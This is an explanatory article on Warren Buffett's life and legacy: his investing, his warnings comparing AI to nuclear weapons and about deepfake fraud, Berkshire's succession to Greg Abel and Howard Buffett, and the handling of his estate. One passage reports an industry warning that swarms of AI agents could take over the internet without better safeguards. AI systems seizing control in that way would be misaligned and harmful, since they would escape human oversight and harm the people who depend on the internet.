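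The S&P 500 fell about another 28% by 9 March 2009. It returned to its October level that July, and five years after the article it was more than 80% higher, before dividends. When Buffett wrote, the index had already fallen about 40% from its peak, and American shares had recovered from every earlier crash, so the advice took more nerve than foresight. But he published it under his own name and invested his own money when many investors were selling.

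Buffett had also been cautious about internet shares in the 1990s, and people criticized him for missing the boom until the bubble burst, according to the Associated Press' *Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway's 'Oracle of Omaha' and billionaire philanthropist, dies* (2026). By the time he spoke about AI, the public knew him as someone who saw risks that others ignored.

### Why he compared AI with nuclear weapons

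Buffett had long considered the nuclear bomb the most important threat to mankind. In *CNBC's Interview with Warren Buffett July 15th 2026 (1080p HD)* (2026), he recalled that he once had "grandiose plans" to use his fortune to reduce the danger. After decades, he concluded that he had almost no chance of succeeding.

He did support more limited efforts. In 2002 he became an adviser to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that former US senator Sam Nunn co-founded. He also gave $50 million towards an international bank of low-enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear power stations. A country that builds its own plant to enrich uranium for fuel can also use it to make material for bombs. The bank gives countries less reason to build one, because they can turn to it if their normal supplier cuts them off. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs the bank, which opened in Kazakhstan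 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement from NTI on the Passing of Warren Buffett*.

His work in insurance also shaped how he thought about rare disasters. In his letter for 2015, he named a successful cyber, biological, nuclear or chemical attack on the United States as the one danger against which he and Munger were powerless. He explained that a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty over enough years. An event with a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year has a 96.6% chance of happening at least once in a century, because the chance of avoiding it for 100 years is (29/30)^100, or about 3.4%.

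Buffett returned to the subject in March 2026, in an interview that CNBC (2026) transcribed. He described how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the United States eventually used the weapon on Japan. Buffett thought the decision to build the bomb was right and could not be undone. He said people had been terrified when two countries had the bomb, and that nine countries now had it.

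Buffett had learned at school that the sun would burn out in 4.5 billion years, which he took "pretty philosophically", but he no longer believed the planet could expect even 500 years. He gave no calculation for that figure, so it shows how alarmed he was more than how likely a nuclear war is.

### His remarks on AI

At Berkshire's 2017 annual meeting, Buffett said AI would be "enormously disruptive" but would help make the economy more efficient. Axios' *Warren Buffett* later cited this warning.

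Early in 2023, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a close friend, showed Buffett ChatGPT. At the annual meeting on 6 May, Buffett called its abilities amazing but said they worried him "because I know we won't be able to un-invent it". He said the United States had built the atom bomb for very good reasons, but he wondered whether the bomb would prove good for the next 200 years of the world. He also adapted a remark of Einstein's, saying that AI could change everything "except how men think and behave". Munger was skeptical of the hype and thought that "old-fashioned intelligence works pretty well".

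That week Buffett also told a local television station that he wanted to ask the program how it would get rid of the human race, then pull the plug before it could act. Fortune (2023) reported both sets of remarks. It also quoted him as saying that nothing in AI would replace "the G", and went on to explain artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. He almost certainly said "Ajit". Futurism reported the same remark as a compliment to Ajit Jain, who ran Berkshire's insurance businesses.

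Buffett began his answer at Berkshire's 2024 meeting by saying, "I don't know anything about AI". He then compared nuclear weapons to a genie that people had let out of its bottle. He called AI "somewhat similar" but said it was only partly out, and that somebody would develop it anyway. "We may wish we'd never seen that genie," he said, "or it may do wonderful things."

Buffett had recently seen a deepfake, an AI-generated video of himself delivering a message he had never given. It was so convincing that he joked he might have sent money to himself. He imagined a parent getting a call from someone who looks like their daughter and says she has crashed her car and needs $50,000. If he wanted to invest in scamming, he said, it would be "the growth industry of all time".

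Buffett's most quoted phrase from that day, "scares the hell out of me", referred to nuclear weapons, as the longer quotation in Fox Business' *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* shows. An Axios headline applied the phrase to AI, which it described as a genie. Buffett ended by saying that AI had enormous potential for good and for harm, that he didn't know how it would turn out, and that he had no advice on how the world should handle it.

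At his last annual meeting as chief executive, in 2025, Buffett said he would rather have Jain than everything AI might produce over the next ten years. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 recalled the remark in its 2026 article *巴菲特警示AI如核武器* ("Buffett warned that AI is like nuclear weapons").

In January 2026, after Buffett stepped down as chief executive, CNBC broadcast a two-hour program of previously unseen interviews with him. IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Compares the Risks of the Rapid Rise of AI* reported his remark that even the smartest people in AI "say they don't know where it's going". He compared them to Columbus, who didn't know where he was going either but could have turned his ships around.

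In May 2026, Greg Abel led the annual meeting for the first time, and the first question came from a video deepfake of Buffett. The fake Buffett introduced himself as "Warren from Omaha", gave his age as 95 and mentioned his fondness for Cherry Coke, while the real Buffett sat in the audience. Abel then revealed that the video was a deepfake. Money (2026) reported that Berkshire had made it from publicly available material with "zero input from Warren". Abel wanted to show shareholders the kind of attack the company had to guard against.

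Berkshire repeatedly warned investors that people were using deepfakes of Buffett to spread false statements. One of these warnings, in November 2025, was titled "It's Not Me".

In an interview during the meeting, Buffett said the worst case would be a really good imitation of a president. He mentioned Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which convinced some listeners that Martians had landed in New Jersey. He said a convincing fake was especially frightening when about nine countries had nuclear weapons (CNBC, 2026). In March he had spoken of a training tape that once looked like a real Soviet attack, and of a president who might have ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A deepfake could cause another false alarm under the same time pressure.

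In July 2026, CNBC asked Buffett about the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies were spending on AI. He said the companies had no choice and that many were "playing a game they don't want to play", because a company that held back could lose its customers to one that didn't.

### How much attention the remarks deserved

Buffett's warning about fraud had the best evidence behind it. He had seen criminals imitate him, and an insurer has to think about how people cheat. He also didn't need technical knowledge to see that a familiar face and voice would make an old scam work better. *Money* cited an estimate that scams using AI increased by more than 1,200% in 2025. That fits his warning, though a percentage that large can reflect a small starting number.

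The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly accurate. In both cases, people had reasons to build something powerful before a rival did, and nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build it. But enriched uranium is scarce and inspectors can count it, which is why a fuel bank can help limit the spread of weapons. Anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can make more copies at almost no cost, so AI may be harder to contain. AI also has far more peaceful uses than a bomb, and Buffett expected great benefits from it. His comparison is a good reason to be careful before releasing something that can't be taken back, but it provides little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

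Buffett's opinions about AI were weakest when he judged what it could or couldn't do. In 2023 he said it couldn't tell jokes. His preference for Jain rested on decades of watching Jain price unusual risks, and he had no comparable basis for judging how AI would develop over the next ten years. He admitted in March 2026 that he was no longer learning new things well and still didn't know what to do with his phone.

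Many people listened to Buffett on AI because they trusted him, regardless of how much he knew about it. Mion (2026) reported in *Warren Buffett remembered as 'one of a kind'* that business leaders, politicians and athletes praised his integrity after his death. He had a long record of admitting mistakes, and he readily said when he didn't understand something. Such candor makes a speaker more believable without making him better informed. A listener could reasonably take his remarks as those of a careful outsider with long experience of risk.

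Buffett invested in AI despite his worries about it. In July 2026 he confirmed that he had initiated Berkshire's investment of about $31 billion in Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the largest developers of AI. He believed that somebody would build the technology anyway, in which case Berkshire's refusal to invest would have made little difference. Every company in the race can reason the same way, which is part of why the race is hard to slow.

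By the time Buffett died, the leaders of some of those companies were asking for AI development to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to reduce its pace. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported his warning that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was debating internally how fast it could safely go.

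When Buffett died that December, 中财网 set his old remarks beside these appeals. His remarks sounded more timely than they had in 2023, although Amodei and others in the industry knew far more about the danger than he did. Buffett had shared their unease, but in his main remarks on AI he had not asked anyone to slow down.

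## How did Buffett hand over Berkshire?

Buffett was hard for Berkshire to replace because people trusted him personally. He was its chief executive, chairman, chief investor and largest shareholder. People began asking about a successor before he turned 65, and he discussed succession with his board for decades, according to The Straits Times' *Warren Buffett’s death isn’t expected to lead to big changes* (2026). He eventually divided the four roles among several people and gave them up in stages.

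| Buffett's role | When he gave it up | Who took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | End of 2025 | Greg Abel |
| Chief investor | Abel had the final say from January 2026; Buffett advised him until December | Abel, with Ted Weschler managing part of the share portfolio |
| Chairman | 18 September 2026 | Howard Buffett, his elder son |
| Largest shareholder | At his death on 1 December 2026 | His three children, until they have given the shares away |

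### Greg Abel

Abel is a Canadian who came to Berkshire from the energy business. In the 1990s he lived a few blocks from Buffett in Omaha, but the two did not meet until 1999, when Buffett was thinking of buying MidAmerican Energy, the utility company where Abel worked. Abel expected him to ask mainly about the company's performance, but Buffett kept asking what could threaten the business. During an energy crisis the next year, some power companies made enormous profits, and Buffett asked whether MidAmerican was making a lot of money too. Abel said no, which Buffett took as a sign that the company wasn't gambling. Abel told both stories in the tribute that Berkshire issued when Buffett died.

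Abel built MidAmerican, later renamed Berkshire Hathaway Energy, into one of the largest power providers in the central and western United States. In 2018 he became a vice chairman of Berkshire and took charge of all its businesses outside insurance, while Ajit Jain took charge of the insurers. Many people had seen Jain as a possible chief executive, but Buffett said Jain did not want the job, according to KSL's *Factbox-Key executives running Berkshire Hathaway's $1 trillion empire*.

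At the 2021 annual meeting, Munger accidentally revealed the board's choice of successor when he assured shareholders that Abel would preserve Berkshire's culture. By the time Abel became chief executive, he had managed the non-insurance businesses for nearly eight years. He was a more demanding boss than Buffett and questioned the heads of subsidiaries closely about strategy, but he still let them run their companies.

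### From the announcement to the first meeting

Buffett told shareholders in the last minutes of the May 2025 annual meeting that he would step down as chief executive at the end of the year. They were shocked, and gave him a standing ovation. Berkshire's shares gained more than 11% over 2025 but ended the year below their level before the announcement, according to OPB's *Warren Buffett officially retires as Berkshire Hathaway’s CEO* (2026). Some investors feared the loss of a "Buffett premium", the extra amount that buyers had supposedly paid for the shares because he was in charge. Such a premium would have shrunk under any successor, so the fall is little evidence about Abel.

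Buffett responded in his Thanksgiving message of 10 November 2025, which Lake (2025) printed in full in *Warren Buffett is ‘going quiet’ after he steps down*. He said he would no longer write the annual report or talk for hours at the annual meeting, but would still write to shareholders each Thanksgiving. He told them he could think of nobody he would rather have manage his savings and theirs than Abel. He also planned to keep a large block of Class A shares, which carry far more votes than the cheaper Class B shares, until shareholders were as comfortable with Abel as they had been with him and Munger.

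In the same message, Buffett said he hoped Berkshire would need only five or six chief executives over the next century. He told the board to avoid anyone who wanted to retire at 65, show off wealth or start a dynasty. He also warned the directors to watch for dementia in a chief executive, and admitted that he and Munger had faced that problem several times and failed to act.

Investors once expected Ted Weschler and Todd Combs, who had helped Buffett choose shares, to take over Berkshire's portfolio. But in later years Buffett said Abel could handle it, and in December 2025 Combs left for JPMorgan Chase. Abel therefore took responsibility for Berkshire's investments as well as its businesses, although he had spent his career running companies.

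Greg Abel became chief executive on 1 January 2026. In his first annual letter, on 28 February, he called Buffett "a very hard act to follow" and promised to run Berkshire in the same way, according to Funk (2026) in *Berkshire Hathaway shareholders just woke up to a letter*. Abel said he would write if something significant happened but would not comment every quarter. He also told shareholders that Buffett was in the office five days a week and available to advise on insurance and investments, according to BHHC's *Message to Shareholders from Greg Abel, CEO, Berkshire Hathaway Inc* (2026).

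The arena was only a little over half full when Abel opened his first annual meeting as chief executive on 2 May. Buffett, whose meetings had recently drawn more than 40,000 people, sat on the floor with the other directors. After a first question from the deepfake, the session was mostly about the businesses. Abel answered questions with Jain, and then with Katie Farmer, who ran BNSF, and Adam Johnson, who oversaw 32 retail and service companies. Funk (2026) reported in *Berkshire’s cash pile hits $397.4 billion as profit more than doubles* that Berkshire had $397.4 billion in cash at the end of March, well above the $288 billion value of its share portfolio.

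Shareholders who came were mostly pleased. Kass, the finance professor who had taken notes at the 2024 meeting, found Abel more serious than Buffett but thought he had proved his competence. Chris Bloomstran, whose investment firm owned Berkshire shares, said that any concerns about Abel "were absolutely put to rest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Investors endorse Greg Abel*). That conclusion was premature, because Abel had shown detailed knowledge of companies he had managed for years, but shareholders could not tell from the meeting how well he would invest $397 billion.

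### Alphabet: who made the decision?

Berkshire's largest new investment of 2026, in Alphabet, shows how closely Buffett and Abel worked together. Berkshire first reported owning Alphabet shares in the third quarter of 2025. It bought nearly 40 million more in the first quarter of 2026 for an estimated $13 billion, according to Business Today's *Warren Buffett changed his mind twice on Big Tech* (2026). In June Abel negotiated the purchase of another 28.6 million shares directly from Alphabet for $10 billion, or about $350 each. By July the whole stake was worth more than $31 billion.

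The June purchase was a private placement, in which Alphabet sold the shares to one chosen investor instead of offering them to the public. It closed on 4 June, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), and was part of a much larger share sale. Alphabet (2026) put the total at $84.75 billion and said the money would fund the expansion of its AI infrastructure and computing capacity. The company expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway bets $10 billion on Alphabet's AI infrastructure buildout*, so Berkshire's $10 billion would pay for less than three weeks of it.

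Buffett said in his July interview with CNBC that he had suggested the Alphabet investment himself, although many investors had assumed it was Abel's idea and a sign of a new approach. He also said that he made no investment without Abel's approval, and that he in turn checked Abel's decisions. They spoke almost every day, and Abel had the final say, according to *巴菲特谈AI股* ("Buffett on AI shares"), a 2026 article by the Chinese financial news outlet 中新经纬.

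Buffett regretted not buying Alphabet much earlier. GEICO had been one of Google's big early advertisers, so he had seen how profitable the advertising business was. But in 2018 he still couldn't tell whether Google would keep its lead in such a fast-changing industry. Even in July 2026 he preferred at least four or five of Berkshire's other holdings.

Abel's record as an investor is hard to judge because the two men shared these decisions. He approved the Alphabet investment and negotiated the largest single purchase, but the idea came from Buffett. In Abel's first year Berkshire also bought Taylor Morrison, a homebuilder, for about $6.8 billion. That deal and the Alphabet placement together used only about 4% of the cash Berkshire held at the end of March.

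### A chairman from the family

On 18 September 2026, Berkshire's board elected Howard Buffett chairman. He was 71 and had been a director since 1993. He was a farmer and former sheriff, ran a foundation concerned with hunger and armed conflict, and had sat on the boards of Coca-Cola and several food and farming companies.

Warren Buffett explained the division of work in a letter released with Berkshire Hathaway's *Warren E. Buffett Becomes Chairman Emeritus, Remains Director* (2026): "Greg runs the company; Howard will guard its culture and values". He compared Howard, his son, to an insurance policy that shareholders owned and hoped never to use. Presumably they would need it if a future chief executive began to damage the company and the board had to step in.

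Howard Buffett had never run a large company, and it seems unlikely that the board would have chosen him as chairman if he had a different father. Ten months before the appointment, Warren Buffett had warned against chief executives who wanted to start a dynasty. Berkshire defended the choice by saying that the chairman would not manage the business and that the appointment followed a long-standing succession plan. Warren Buffett added that Howard's 33 years as a director were a longer apprenticeship than he himself had served before taking over at 34. Susan Decker, who is not a family member, remained lead independent director.

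Those answers deal with Howard Buffett's experience and limited powers, but he also has a conflict of interest. He leads a board that should act for all shareholders, while he and his siblings control the largest block of votes and run the charities that will receive the shares. A higher share price benefits everyone, but the charities and other owners may disagree about when Berkshire should pay out cash, because the charities must receive their shares by the end of 2034 and many other owners intend to hold theirs for much longer.

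### The last message and Buffett's death

Buffett published his final Thanksgiving message, much shorter than the previous year's, on 16 November 2026, along with a gift of Berkshire shares worth about $5.5 billion to his family's foundations. He wrote about teachers who had helped him and Munger without expecting anything in return, and asked readers to thank someone like that in their own lives. He thought kindness grew like an investment, at "a better rate than anything Charlie and I ever bought". Pollard (2026) reported in *Warren Buffett says kindness 'compounds' as he gifts about $5.5 billion* that his confidence in Berkshire was as strong as ever.

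Buffett died fifteen days later. Abel wrote that he and Buffett had talked business over ice cream the week before. Abel lost an adviser he had consulted almost daily, but no executive had to change jobs, because Buffett had already given up every post except his seat on the board.

According to The Straits Times, CFRA Research analyst Cathy Seifert said investors would watch whether Abel changed how Berkshire used its money, since that had been Buffett's specialty. In September, Buffett had written that Abel had been making the important decisions for some time and that he had not needed to think twice about any of them. Buffett was better placed than most to judge, but he had also chosen Abel and had reason to reassure shareholders. Outsiders will get better evidence from what Abel buys in the next market crash, when Berkshire's cash will be most useful.

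### What happens to his shares

In 2006 Buffett pledged to give away all his Berkshire shares. In 2010 he promised more than 99% of his wealth to charity in his letter for the Giving Pledge, a campaign he started with Bill and Melinda Gates to persuade rich Americans to give away at least half of theirs. By his death he had donated shares worth at least $66 billion when he gave them, according to Hanson (2026), *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*.

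Berkshire Hathaway later reported that Buffett owned 474,998 Class A shares in 2006, worth about $43 billion. After his last gift he had 182,140 left, so he had given away more than 60%. The remaining shares were worth about $157 billion when he died, more than three times the value of his entire 2006 holding.

Most of the early gifts went to the Gates Foundation, which received more than $47 billion. In July 2026 Buffett left it out of his gifts for the first time. He called Bill Gates's association with Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, "distasteful", but said he had changed his giving because his children were ready to distribute the money. Gates has denied knowing about Epstein's continuing crimes, and prosecutors have not charged him with any crime connected to Epstein.

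The remaining shares will go to four family foundations by 31 December 2034. Buffett's daughter, Susie, runs the Sherwood Foundation, which supports early childhood education, and chairs the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, which has funded reproductive health care. Howard and his younger brother, Peter, each run one of the other two. Buffett's 2024 plan had given the children about ten years after his death to distribute the shares. He set a fixed date instead because they were getting older, and Susie will be 81 by then.

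To meet the deadline, Buffett's children will have to transfer the equivalent of almost 22,800 Class A shares a year, on average, from 2027 to 2034. That is about 60% more than the 14,150 he gave in two donations in July and November 2026. At the share price when he died, it comes to nearly $20 billion a year. The deadline applies only to transferring the shares, so the foundations can take longer to spend the money.

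How the shares will reach the foundations is less clear. Sorace (2026), in *Where Warren Buffett's $157B fortune goes next*, described a charitable trust in which the three children must all agree, as Buffett had planned in 2024. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*, noted that the July statement did not say whether the shares would pass through the trust or go directly to the foundations. If the trust holds the shares, a disagreement among the children could block a decision about the entire stake.

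Buffett owned only about 13% of Berkshire at his death but controlled nearly a third of its votes, because the company has two classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote and converts into 1,500 Class B shares, which together carry 0.15 of a vote. Buffett converted his Class A shares before he gave them away, so each gift eliminated 85% of the votes those shares had carried. If his children do the same, the family's voting power will shrink with every donation, even if the foundations never sell a share.

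Until then, the family can protect Abel from investors who want Berkshire to pay a dividend or break itself up, both of which Buffett resisted. Seifert expected more pressure for such changes once the shares were gone. If Abel is still chief executive at the end of 2034, when he will be 72, he will have to persuade shareholders without the Buffett family's votes.
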